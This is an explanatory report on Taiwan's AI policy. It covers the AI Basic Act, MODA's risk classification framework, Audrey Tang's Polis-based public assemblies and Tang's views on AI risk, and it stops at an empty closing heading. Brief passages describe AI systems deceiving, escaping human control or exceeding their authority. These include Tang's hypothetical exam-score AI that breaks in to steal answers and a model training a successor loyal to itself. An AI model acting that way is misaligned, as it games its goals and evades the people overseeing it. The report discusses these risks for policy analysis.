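# Taiwan's AI policy leaders: Audrey Tang, the Taiwan AI Academy and the defence think tank INDSR

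## Who decides AI policy in Taiwan, and how does its AI law treat risk?

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including those used to train AI models, and its government treats AI as an industry to promote. Since 14 January 2026 it has also had a framework law, the AI Basic Act (some official pages call it the AI Fundamental Act). Taiwan's best-known voice on AI abroad is Audrey Tang, a programmer who was the country's first minister of digital affairs from 2022 to 2024. At home, the Taiwan AI Academy (AIA), a non-profit training body, and the Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), a think tank funded mainly by the government, also take positions on AI. The power to make rules lies with the cabinet, its ministries and the parliament, not with Tang or either organisation.

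### The offices that count

Taiwan's president appoints the premier, who leads the cabinet (the Executive Yuan). Cho Jung-tai has been premier since May 2024. When reporters asked about a cabinet reshuffle on 1 December 2026, just after local elections, Cho replied that nobody had yet discussed one in depth (黃, 2026, *選後內閣該改組？*). Cho's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has no majority in the parliament, the Legislative Yuan. The Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party can outvote it, and did so on one central point of the AI law.

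The premier chairs the National AI Strategy Special Committee, the top body for AI policy. Article 6 of the Act, whose official Chinese text is the Presidential Office's (總統府) *人工智慧基本法* (2026), requires the premier to bring together scholars, industry, civil groups, ministers and heads of local government to coordinate and supervise AI affairs and set national AI guidelines. Except in emergencies, the committee has to meet only once a year. *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026) dates its creation to March 2026, but on 21 May Cho still spoke of it as a future body.

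The National AI Strategy Committee first met on 23 June 2026. At the meeting, Cho set out a vision of "sovereign AI", meaning AI models, data and computing power that a country controls itself, with education, medicine, finance and justice as demonstration fields (CNA, *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法*, 2026). Two members with their own power bases, the KMT mayors Chiang Wan-an of Taipei and Lu Shiow-yen of Taichung, did not attend (陳, *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, 2026).

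The committee may meet only once a year, so government agencies run policy from day to day. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the central authority under the Act, and it staffs the committee and drafts the national guidelines. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, in Chinese 數位發展部), founded in August 2022, writes the method other ministries use to judge AI risks. The ministries and commissions in charge of fields such as finance, health or labour are the most likely to affect a company, because they make the rules for their own fields and can restrict or ban a use of AI there.

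MODA has had three ministers: Tang from August 2022 to May 2024, Huang Yen-nun from May 2024 to the end of August 2025, and Lin Yi-jing since September 2025. Lin was still minister on 12 November 2026, according to 報新聞's *資訊月暨教育科技展開幕 卓榮泰：投入117億推AI人才方舟* (2026). Tang, who started MODA's public consultations on AI, has since been cyber ambassador-at-large, a role without a ministry, and a fellow at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI.

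### From the 2024 drafts to the final text

KMT legislators moved early, presenting a draft basic act on AI in March 2024, a week after the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. The Taipei Times reported that Wu Tsung-hsien wanted a legal basis for AI "with distinct Taiwanese characteristics" and hoped to calm fears that AI would replace workers. Ko Ju-chun complained that Taiwan was lagging badly in AI, and their colleague Hung Meng-kai urged the cabinet to bring forward its own version.

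The NSTC published a draft of the AI Basic Act on 15 July 2024 and took comments until 13 September, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Legislative Yuan adopted Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including design requirement*. In 2025, MODA took over the bill and began work on the risk framework at the same time, while parliament held hearings from April, according to MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. The cabinet approved its bill on 28 August 2025, and parliament passed the law on 23 December.

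In *New Development* (2025), the law firm K&L Gates compared the cabinet bill with the NSTC draft and found it slightly revised, with a few real changes. The cabinet would create no new agency, and MODA would coordinate the other agencies. MODA would also have to issue rules restricting or prohibiting harmful uses of AI, and national security was now among the grounds for doing so. The bill would require the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI and how victims get relief, but would exempt research and development before a system goes into use.

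Parliament kept the research exemption but took the lead role away from MODA. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reported that KMT and Taiwan People's Party legislators named the NSTC as the competent authority over the objections of the DPP, which argued that basic laws traditionally name none. If K&L Gates read the cabinet bill correctly, the duty to restrict or ban a harmful use also moved. The final law gives it to the ministry in charge of the field, and MODA only supplies the method and helps. The NSTC therefore leads on paper, but a dozen or so other bodies would have to act on MODA's method. Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, immediately asked whether the NSTC or MODA should manage the rules beneath the Act.

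### What the Act tells government to do

The Act has 20 articles. Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to turn input or sensed data into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's goals may be explicit or implicit. The definition has no threshold for size or computing power, and no later article creates a special class for the largest models.

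Article 4 sets seven principles for government to follow when it promotes AI:

- sustainable development and well-being, including training that helps people adapt to AI
- human autonomy, which covers fundamental rights and room for human oversight
- privacy and data governance, with as little personal data as possible
- security and safety
- transparency and explainability, through suitable disclosure or labelling of what AI produces
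- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability, both inside an organisation and towards society

Under Article 5, the government should avoid uses of AI that injure people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, that damage social order, national security or the environment, or that break existing law through bias, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation or fabrication. The government is the subject of the sentence in the Chinese text, but English summaries tend to blur who bears this duty. Focus Taiwan wrote that AI applications must not cause such harm, and Digital Policy Alert wrote that the Act will apply to providers and users of AI.

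A later clause in the same article comes closest to placing a duty on companies. Once the ministry in charge, after consulting MODA, finds that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, that product or system must carry clear cautions or warnings. MODA reads the clause as an instruction to ministries to require this label from the firms they oversee.

Articles 16 and 17 contain the law's main provisions on risk. Article 16 makes MODA responsible for promoting a risk classification framework that fits international standards. Each ministry must then follow that framework in writing the risk-based rules its field needs, and must help industry draw up its own codes. If a use causes the harms in Article 5, the ministry is to restrict or prohibit it under the law. Article 17 requires the government to make clear who is liable for high-risk AI and on what conditions, and to set up remedies,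 compensation or insurance. Research is exempt until a developer tests a system in real-world conditions or builds a product or service on the research.

The Act contains no fines or other penalties. Under Article 11, where rules conflict, officials should give priority to new technology and services, provided that these respect the seven principles. A Taiwanese company that breaks no other law can therefore ignore the Act for now, though it would be wise to follow what its ministry does next.

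### How ministries are to judge risk

MODA (數位發展部) published its method, the Risk Classification Framework (*人工智慧風險分類框架*), on 7 July 2026. Under the framework, a ministry lists the uses of AI in its field, identifies the risks of each use by checking it against 20 types of risk, assesses how serious those risks are, and responds to them.

| Group | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| A. Flaws in the design of the system | A1 security holes and attacks; A2 lack of transparency; A3 behaviour that departs from human intent and social values; A4 dangerous capabilities; A5 privacy; A6 intellectual property; A7 discrimination; A8 false or misleading information |
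| B. Problems in use | B1 over-reliance; B2 loss of human autonomy; B3 illegal content; B4 fraud and deepfakes; B5 cyberattacks; B6 AI agents acting beyond their authority |
| C. Effects on society and the environment | C1 disorderly competition between firms and states; C2 concentration of power; C3 inequality and worse jobs; C4 damage to the value of human creative work; C5 environmental harm; C6 cognitive warfare and information sovereignty |

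At the third step, officials must judge the risk of a use without counting existing laws, administrative measures or technical protections. The possibility of serious harm to national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment is enough to make it a high-risk AI application. Officials consider safeguards only at the fourth step, so a ministry cannot keep a dangerous use out of the high-risk class by pointing to its own good rules.

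An appendix gives one-line examples of serious harm. One example for type B6 is an AI agent that carries out unauthorised financial transactions and causes heavy losses. MODA does not analyse this example in detail, but its checklist shows how the Financial Supervisory Commission, which oversees banks, might analyse it.

The commission would first describe the use: say, a bank's agent that plans and makes payments for customers, with the model behind it, the data it draws on, and the people who build, deploy, use or feel the effects of it. Then it would tick yes, no or not applicable for each of the 20 types. B6 gets a yes, since an agent may drift from its instructions or gain access that nobody granted. At the third step the commission would ignore the bank's spending limits and human sign-offs and ask only whether the agent could do serious damage to property. It could, so the use is high-risk.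 (A commission unable to tell would have to monitor the use and look again at the next review.)

Existing rules count only at this stage. The commission issued guidelines on AI for financial firms in June 2024, and Tseng describes them as administrative guidance that works as a de facto standard of care. An official might well score the guidelines as partial coverage and add an outside audit, activity logs or approval before launch. Because the use is high-risk, the bank must also display a warning, and the commission has to decide who pays when the agent makes a mistake. A ban would follow only if no available technique could control the risk. The form also includes a question on whether each new measure might hold back innovation, and ministries must weigh what would be lost by not adopting AI at all.

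The 20 types include loss of human control and dangerous capabilities. Under A3, MODA describes systems whose faulty goals lead to behaviour that people cannot easily correct. A4 covers deception, manipulation, and the ability to acquire resources or develop new capabilities without help. Such a system could cause large-scale damage if someone misuses it or it gets out of control. B6 adds chains of AI agents that trigger one another faster than people can intervene. In an expert questionnaire sent out in January 2026, MODA had described loss of control more bluntly, writing that highly autonomous systems might improve themselves and escape human control. The July text of A3 omits that sentence, although A4 includes some of its content.

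So the concern is on the list, but the scheme has a weakness: it assesses only particular uses, each within a particular ministry's field. No ministry is responsible for a new frontier model from an American laboratory until, for example, a bank or hospital in Taiwan uses it. The cabinet has also shown little interest in the wider question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The cabinet's spokesperson, Michelle Lee, responded by citing Cho's line that computing power is national power, and the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, said that continued development remained the trend (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). The cabinet plans to spend more than NT$130 billion over four years on its main AI programme.

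MODA limits the framework mainly to civilian uses and leaves AI systems for defence purposes to defence law, and so to the defence ministry, which has its own AI office. MODA added this exclusion, which is not in the Act. The exclusion is not entirely clear-cut, since the appendix's examples of harm to national security include a major defence decision system whose algorithm nobody can audit.

### What the experts feared, and the Chinese models

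When parliament passed the Act, it also adopted a resolution giving MODA and other ministries three months to assess the effects of AI on children, human rights and gender equality. They met the deadline in March 2026. MODA collected 38 usable questionnaires from experts and agencies, who scored 18 scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The risk value is the product of the two scores, with a maximum of 25.

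Deepfakes ranked first in two of the three 2026 reports by 數位發展部. *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告*, on children, gave fraud by impersonation and sexual extortion with synthetic images a score of 18.62, ahead of recommendation algorithms that push harmful content. *AI 應用發展性別影響評估報告*, on gender, gave deepfakes 19.52, the highest score in any of the three reports. *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, on human rights, ranked easier cyberattacks first, at 19.11.

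AI that manipulates, deceives or evades oversight ranked only 13th of 18 in the human rights survey. The questionnaire's general description of misaligned goals mentions escape from human control, but the scenario that respondents scored under that heading was about algorithms that optimise for efficiency targets, such as faster screening of applications. Respondents therefore didn't rate loss of control itself, and the ranking doesn't show that Taiwanese experts consider it minor. The human rights report also contradicts itself on the neighbouring item, manipulation. Its text presents this as a rare case where impact exceeds likelihood, but its table gives 4.14 for likelihood and 3.67 for impact.

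MODA acknowledges other limits. The work was done quickly and relied on experts rather than people affected by AI, and the scores record opinions at one moment. The experts' comments are perhaps more useful than the ranking. Experts on children's risks asked for a complaints procedure under almost every heading and suggested that platforms turn off behaviour-based recommendations for minors by default. Experts on gender wanted suppliers to disclose the balance of men and women in their training data. MODA presents all this as material for later study, not commitments, but it is considering a permanent assessment mechanism, according to its *AI Impact Assessment*.

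The government has been much firmer on Chinese-made AI, and acted without waiting for the Act. In November 2025 Isabel Hou, the deputy digital minister, told legislators that all government agencies were banned from using AI applications developed in China. The National Security Bureau had tested five of them, DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, using MODA's evaluation framework. The Taipei Times reported that the bureau found cybersecurity risks and output containing Communist Party propaganda, historical bias and disinformation. The public and companies received only warnings. Asked about a general ban, Hou called it an option to consider "within the scope of legal authority".

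### The clock to January 2028, and the charge of vagueness

Article 18 gives the government until January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to bring its laws and measures into line with it. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) reports the stages Cho laid out on 21 May 2026. Agencies were to finish risk assessments of their own AI use by July 2026 and set up internal controls within a year, and ministries have until January 2028 to issue rules and industry guidelines for their fields. The health ministry issued guidelines on generative AI for medical institutions on 29 May 2026, and the labour ministry is preparing guidance on AI in hiring and staff monitoring.

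Critics say the Act settles little by itself. Focus Taiwan noted on the day the Act passed that it had no provisions for enforcing its principles. In a *Liberty Times* opinion piece, *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序*, 再米 (2026) argued that the new committee was not enough. The piece said the government must turn its division of labour into a procedure for assigning responsibility that ordinary people can understand, with remedies when things go wrong.

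Tseng, a lawyer at the Taipei firm Lee and Li, defends the Act in an article that the firm sponsored. Tseng argues that it is a framework statute meant to make the government take action. Banks, hospitals and broadcasters face different risks, and their own regulators know them best. The seven principles give those regulators a common standard, and the deadline gives them a reason to move quickly. Tseng adds that people have some protection in the meantime, because laws on personal data, employment and consumer protection already apply to AI.

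That defence is sound on design, but it depends on rules that mostly do not exist yet. Its best example, the finance guidelines, predates the Act and carries no penalties. Tseng and Cheng point out in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not directly bind anyone outside government. Article 17 gives someone harmed by a high-risk system today no new claim, only a promise that officials will create one. Each ministry writes rules as the risks in its field require, so one that sees little need could reach January 2028 with few rules written, and the Act provides no sanction for that.

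## How did Audrey Tang's public consultations on AI work, and what came of them?

Taiwan consulted its public on AI well before it had an AI law. As digital minister, Tang oversaw two "alignment assemblies", public consultations meant to guide the people who build or govern AI. The 2023 assembly collected volunteers' opinions on generative AI, and no known rule came out of it. In March 2024, 447 people recruited through text messages to random recipients discussed AI and false information. Four months later Taiwan had a law that can make online platforms pay for losses from fraudulent advertisements. Tang presents that law as the citizens' work. Records from the Ministry of Digital Affairs support a more modest claim, that participants favoured being tough on platforms when the government was already acting against scam advertisements.

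### How Polis finds agreement

The 2023 consultation began on Polis, open-source software for finding statements that opposing camps agree on. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. Organisers post a question. Participants answer in short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. They cannot reply to one another, which limits quarrels.

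The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, counting agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces the table to a flat map on which people who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the people into two to five groups. The software never analyses the wording of the statements.

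For each statement *c* and group *g*, Polis estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree:

P(g, c) = (1 + members of g who agree with c) ÷ (2 + members of g who voted on c)

The added 1 and 2 stop small numbers from misleading. With no votes the estimate is ½, and a single "agree" raises it only to ⅔. The consensus score multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

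One low estimate drags down the whole product, and this protects minorities. Suppose a conversation has a large group and a small one, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Large group (198 voters) | Small group (48 voters) | Overall agreement | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 189 agree: 190/200 = 0.95 | 4 agree: 5/50 = 0.10 | 78% | 0.095 |
| Y | 129 agree: 130/200 = 0.65 | 29 agree: 30/50 = 0.60 | 64% | 0.39 |

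A headcount would put X first. Polis scores Y four times as high, because hardly anyone in the small group supports X.

Tang has overstated this protection. According to the transcript in MODA's *Conversation with OpenAI*, Tang told OpenAI in 2023 that 10,000 people voting identically would merge into one point on the map and could not make a minority disappear. Such voters would share a point, but each would still have a row in the table. Together they could shift the averages and the map's axes, and swing the agreement rate of whichever group they joined.

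Platitudes also score well. OpenAI's Arka Dhar told Tang that nearly everyone will agree that the sky is blue, but details divide people. Tang replied that bland statements are useful early on because they show hostile camps that agreement is possible. Tang said a conversation should then run for three or four weeks so that people come back with specifics.

In the best-known case, activists from g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic programmers, used Polis in 2015 to discuss Uber as part of a rule-making process called vTaiwan. The 1,238 people in the final analysis split into camps for and against the company, but both camps wanted fair regulation and liability insurance. Tang credits vTaiwan with half a dozen laws and regulations.

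### The 2023 assembly

On 25 May 2023 MODA became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit. Divya Siddarth, a former Microsoft researcher, and Saffron Huang, a former Google DeepMind engineer, had started CIP the year before. MODA wanted to build public agreement on what Taiwan needed from AI and what risks it faced (MODA, 2023).

By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on the ministry's Polis site. Polis sorted 260 of the voters into three groups: one optimistic about AI tools, one fairly neutral, and one more concerned with human contact. MODA's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists the statements with the most support. Some made specific proposals. Of those who voted on each, 95% wanted labels showing the sources behind AI-generated content, and 92% wanted civil servants to have training before they used AI at work. Others bore out Dhar's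 worry, such as the statement that people should approach AI with a positive attitude, which 94% agreed with.

National Chengchi University then ran a workshop in Taipei in August and another in Tainan in September, with 95 participants in total. Each workshop opened with a short play in which an office worker enters an AI-made picture in a photo competition and a schoolboy's face-swapping program causes trouble in class. Participants at each table then discussed one of six subjects: the government's own use of AI, regulation, false information, open data, intellectual property, and education. The questions included whether an AI could own copyright and how instant answers would affect pupils' thinking.

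One of the main concerns in Taipei was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI frees. Participants also asked for regular public hearings, marks on AI-generated work, clear regulation and more training. Most participants had volunteered through an ideas competition, over 60% worked in digital technology or design, and 61% were men. The university acknowledged that the group was unusual and said the effect on policy had yet to be determined. Tang said in 2024 that the assembly had helped write a "constitutional" document for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model.

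American AI companies took part in related exercises. CIP and OpenAI surveyed a representative sample of a thousand Americans. Before the report was out, Tang interpreted the responses as an objection to OpenAI adjusting one system for everybody in private. CIP also worked with Anthropic, using Polis to collect the public's principles for a "collective constitution", a text for a model to follow. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist who advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, joined Tang in arguing for citizens' assemblies on AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

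### The 2024 assembly

MODA recruited for the next assembly by lottery, sending text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. It received 1,760 usable replies, from which the organisers chose participants to match the population by gender, age and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 of them met online in 44 groups of about ten. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the event with MODA and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, as the lab confirms in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

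AI only facilitated the discussion, by showing transcripts, summarising, limiting interruptions and encouraging quiet people to speak. Tang says each table of ten could put forward only ideas that all its members could live with, so the most drastic proposals went no further.

Tang describes three proposals that emerged:

- Platforms should label an advertisement "probably scam" unless an advertiser with a verified identity has digitally signed it.
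- If someone loses money to an unsigned investment scam, the platform should cover the full loss.
- If a foreign platform such as TikTok ignores the liability rules, Taiwan should slow down connections to its videos.

All three survived the final vote, Tang says, with more than 85% happy with the package and the rest able to live with it.

MODA's report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, describes a rather different event, a deliberative poll in which people answered the same questions before and after discussing how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". The four set topics did not include fraud, and the report records no vote on Tang's package. Tang said within days of the event that participants favoured digital signatures, so the story is not a later invention, and the report may omit what individual tables proposed.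 But the report's only results near 85% are for other questions.

| Proposal in the poll | Support after discussion | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should label AI-generated content or make users do so with a watermark | 88.4% and 89.7% | −4.4 and −2.5 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until someone reviews and corrects them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
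| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Discussion made people more cautious about most proposals, and much more cautious about disclosing algorithms. It did not settle the first topic, whether to rely on platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3% said platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86.2% said the government should, so many people must have agreed with both.

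Tang calls the 447 participants statistically the same as the wider population. They roughly matched it in gender, age and region, but about 88% had been to college, and 93% used a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. Fewer than 1% of the text messages had brought a usable reply.

### What entered the law

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024, according to MODA's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. That was four months after the assembly, not two as Tang says, and Tang had left office by then. The law firm Winkler Partners, in *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, sets out the duties of the platforms it covers, which include those of Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok. Each proposal in Tang's account has a counterpart in the Act:

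| Proposal, as Tang tells it | What the Act requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Label unsigned advertisements "probably scam" | No such label. Platforms must verify advertisers and generally name them and their funders. A digital signature is one accepted method; one-time passwords and bank account checks are others. |
| Make platforms cover victims' losses | A platform shares liability with the advertiser if it fails to act on a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it. |
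| Slow down platforms that ignore the rules | For serious or persistent violations, officials may restrict traffic or block access altogether. |

The first two are weaker than the proposals, and the third goes further. The Act also requires advertisements to disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person. This requirement is the closest match to a result in MODA's report, in which nearly nine in ten participants wanted labels on AI-generated content.

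Some of this was under way before the text messages were sent. In March 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the parliament's finance committee had asked MODA and the financial regulator to tackle illegal investment advertisements. By October 2023, the newspaper reported, platforms had to remove such an advertisement within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation. The issue was therefore on the agenda before the assembly met. The assembly probably helped the government show that strict rules had public support, which matters in a country wary of censorship.

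MODA first used its new powers in May 2025, when it fined Meta NT$1 million over two advertisements that did not name their advertiser and funder. Tang later said that Facebook's fines came to almost NT$20 million and had changed its behaviour. The maximum fine for severe breaches is NT$100 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

### Did the scams stop?

Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved". Tang attributes the figure to official sources without naming any, and on another occasion applied it to impersonation advertisements instead of scams.

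The available official figures measure other things, and they are mixed. The cabinet's anti-fraud centre reported in March 2025 that investment scams had fallen from 186 cases a day in December to 90, a drop of 52%, though TVBS News, in *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025), gave it as 48%. But reports of scam advertisements on Meta and Google rose by 7.1% in the first five months of 2025 from a year earlier, according to financial regulator figures that 陳于晴 reported for the news site 鉅亨網. MODA announced in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026.

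Reports can rise because people have learned to spot scams, and removals depend partly on how hard a platform looks for them. Both figures are therefore compatible with a 94% fall in the narrow category of deepfake impersonations, but they suggest that scam advertising as a whole is far from solved.

The timing fits Tang's explanation, since the identity checks began on 1 January 2025, in the middle of the fall in investment scams. But other kinds of scam fell by 20% over the same months. Scam calls and texts, which the advertising rules do not cover, fell by 37% in 2025, according to the maker of a caller-identification app (Focus Taiwan, *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan*, 2026). Platforms were also improving their detection and sharing intelligence with the government. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the drop the Act caused. Even if the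 Act caused all of it, Taiwan might have passed the Act without an assembly.

### No sign of influence on the AI Basic Act

There is no evidence that either assembly changed the text of the AI Basic Act. The cabinet was drafting the Act when MODA joined CIP in 2023, and the ministry hoped to give policymakers useful information. MODA's *Alignment Assemblies* repeats this hope without naming a result. MODA's report on the 2024 assembly links the discussions to only one bill, the anti-fraud bill. Participants wanted AI output labelled, and the Act's transparency principle mentions labelling, but so do many AI policies elsewhere.

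### The critics and Tang's replies

Officials can ignore an assembly's recommendations. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a familiar pattern in which citizens deliberate and make recommendations, and the institution responds opaquely or not at all. Tang accepts that this is a danger, and contributed to Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025), which warns that online platforms can attract engagement without giving people real influence.

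Tang's remedy is for officials to commit themselves in advance. In 2023 Tang advised OpenAI to promise to answer, for example, the ten statements with the broadest support, whatever those turned out to be. In Tokyo in July 2026, Tang said that people should know beforehand exactly whom and what their input would affect. Tang also thinks officials should promise not to do certain things, such as censor everything online, even if a popular vote demands it. MODA only partly met this standard in 2024. It took the results to technology companies within a month, and the companies were open to letting MODA's evaluation centre test their models, but it is unclear from MODA's report what happened to most of the proposals.

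Organisers also have power over the questions. Polis participants can add their own statements, but organisers write the first ones and moderators can delete others, which Small and colleagues admit may introduce bias. Tang addresses this by sharing out the opening statements. The Uber consultation had nine: three about the voters themselves, three from ministries that disagreed with one another, and three based on the positions of Uber, the taxi union and drivers' co-operatives. Tang also recommends a neutral host and an open online stage to set the agenda. In 2024 Tang asked people by text message what Taiwan should do, but the research team supplied the four topics and the policy options. The team was working for MODA, which was about to become the platforms' regulator.

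Tang trusts a lottery to produce a representative group. Organisers invite perhaps a hundred times as many people as they need, and replace anyone who declines with someone similar. In 2024 MODA invited over 400 times as many as it needed and still ended up with a highly educated group, because matching people by age, gender and region does not correct for differences in who replies. Tang acknowledges a different gap, which is that Taiwan has 20 national languages but holds its deliberations in Mandarin. In 2023 Tang thought that using GPT-4 would make this worse.

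Weinberg also worries that AI summaries smooth over disagreement and lose unusual views. This objection applies to the 2024 system, which used AI to summarise but not to make decisions. It applies less to Polis, whose score depends on votes. But a minority too small to form its own group has no separate term in the Polis formula, and a larger group can outvote it.

Some questions may not suit a lay assembly. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens are well placed to say what society values and how much risk it should bear, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical failure, however, takes speed and expertise. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance and leave officials to act within them. National Chengchi University similarly concluded that many participants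 in the 2023 workshops knew too little about how AI works in practice, and it recommended narrower topics and participants with direct experience.

Tang's approach leaves room for this division of labour. Tang told OpenAI that a community should agree on the problem and its values before looking for solutions. Tang's 2026 argument for binding officials beforehand is also close to Xiyue's idea for emergencies. Scam advertisements suited a lay assembly unusually well, since most people have seen one and the main dispute is over who should pay. A table of ten participants would find it much harder to judge whether a new model is likely to deceive its testers.

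## What does Audrey Tang think the dangers of AI are, and what do they propose?

Tang thinks that AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone can check it, and that it could do permanent damage long before it threatened human survival. They want developers to speed up the uses of AI that people can check and to move computing power away from systems nobody understands, but they don't want a general halt. They also want institutions that let the people affected by a system correct or abandon it. These ideas work best for AI that a community runs itself and much less well for a new model inside a foreign laboratory, which is the most worrying case by Tang's own argument.

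### One system or many

In 2024 Tang and the economist Glen Weyl published the book *Plurality*. The title is their name for technology that helps people cooperate without giving up their differences. It began as a pun on the Mandarin word *shuwei*, which means both "digital" and "plural". Tang recalled in *AI and Democracy* (2025), an episode of the Oxford podcast Accelerating AI Ethics, that they used the pun in 2016 when writing their own job description as a minister.

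Tang contrasts plurality with the "singularity", in which an AI system trains a better version of itself, that version trains a better one still, and people drop out of the process. The result would be one system more capable than everyone. Tang objects to this even if the system is benevolent, and told an Oxford conference in March 2026 that people who leave every decision to a wise machine will lose the ability to govern themselves, just as people who send a robot to the gym don't build muscle. A single system is also a single point of failure. Tang would rather see a school, a clinic and a trade union each run its own assistant, which its members could inspect and replace. Tang admits that this is less efficient but says the inefficiency is deliberate.

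Tang doesn't always follow this advice. In the same speech they described an online exercise in which hundreds of AI agents deliberated on behalf of real people, and 85% favoured aligning AI through democratic processes over giving it fixed values. Tang called this an amazing outcome, even though the people hadn't done the deliberating themselves.

### Why irreversible harm is enough

Tang set out their view of the risk in September 2026 for the Japanese television programme *Hōdō 1930*. The answers in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), part of an online archive of speeches, amount to an argument in four steps:

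1. What AI can do grows month by month.
2. Society's means of checking it grow more slowly. Code, persuasion and mathematics each need a different kind of check, and if any one falls behind, AI may become impossible to stop.
3. A system that nobody can check or stop may do irreversible harm.
4. Such harm can destroy people's ability to cooperate, which they need in order to recover, so the next disaster is worse.

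For the second step, Tang compares AI with social media. Countries had well over a decade to adjust their laws and habits to social media, which still works in much the same way, and checks on it are only now catching up. For the third, Tang imagines an AI whose only goal is a high exam score and which breaks into the teacher's office to steal the answers. In the fourth and most original step, Tang says that if an AI wrecked video calls and shared documents, countries could not work together in real time during the next pandemic, and the virus might do dozens of times more harm. This mechanism is plausible, though the multiple is a guess.

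Tang's case therefore does not depend on extinction. They cite the Morris worm, a self-copying program that paralysed a sizeable share of the early internet, as an example of harm that people could undo, and call it a "warning shot".

Governments can also use this distinction to decide where to be strict. In a talk in August 2026, transcribed on SayIt (2026), Tang said that institutions should form around the irreversible harms and leave people free to experiment elsewhere. Tang counts a flood of false information as reversible and a concentration of power as irreversible. The distinction is less clear than that, because the effects of false information that decides an election are hard to reverse.

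Tang is fairly calm about AI that trains AI, at least in its present form. They told the Japanese programme that OpenAI's large model Sol had handled the later training of a smaller one, Luna, on fairly brief instructions from researchers. Sol chose the settings, allocated the chips and launched the run. Tang doesn't think this is necessarily dangerous, because the small model is usually less capable than the large one. People worry about a large model training an even larger one without the understanding the job requires. In a May 2025 interview on SayIt, Tang had told Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* that the danger was that nobody could tell whether such a model was making its successor loyal to humanity or to itself.

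### Bicycles, rockets and a pause

Tang says "AI" is as broad a term as "means of transport", which covers everything from bicycles to rockets. Tang thinks developers should keep accelerating translation, because it is safe and helps countries cooperate. Tang also proposes that they take the computing power they would spend on systems no one can understand and use it in areas known to be safe.

Tang also thinks developers should decide what a model is for before they train it. People can work out how to check a model that folds proteins or clothes, but a model that can do anything, and decides for itself what to do, is the hardest to check. Tang has added that narrow models make fewer things up and can run on local hardware.

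Tang's proposal differs from a general pause, such as the six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of AI that Elon Musk and others called for in a March 2023 open letter (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Tang wants most work to continue. But the difference may be small for the companies building the most powerful general models. If they took Tang's advice, they would stop building systems they didn't understand, with no date for starting again.

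Tang went further in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, published in January on SayIt (2026). Tang said developers should have to build a "glass horse", a system people can see into, before they deploy it. Tang also said nobody can reliably interpret transformers, the dominant design in AI. If that is right, no leading model would qualify, which makes the condition much stricter than a six-month pause.

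The safe tools also depend on the risky ones. Tang translated the August talk with a small model that other developers had derived from Qwen, a general-purpose Chinese model.

### What Tang has signed

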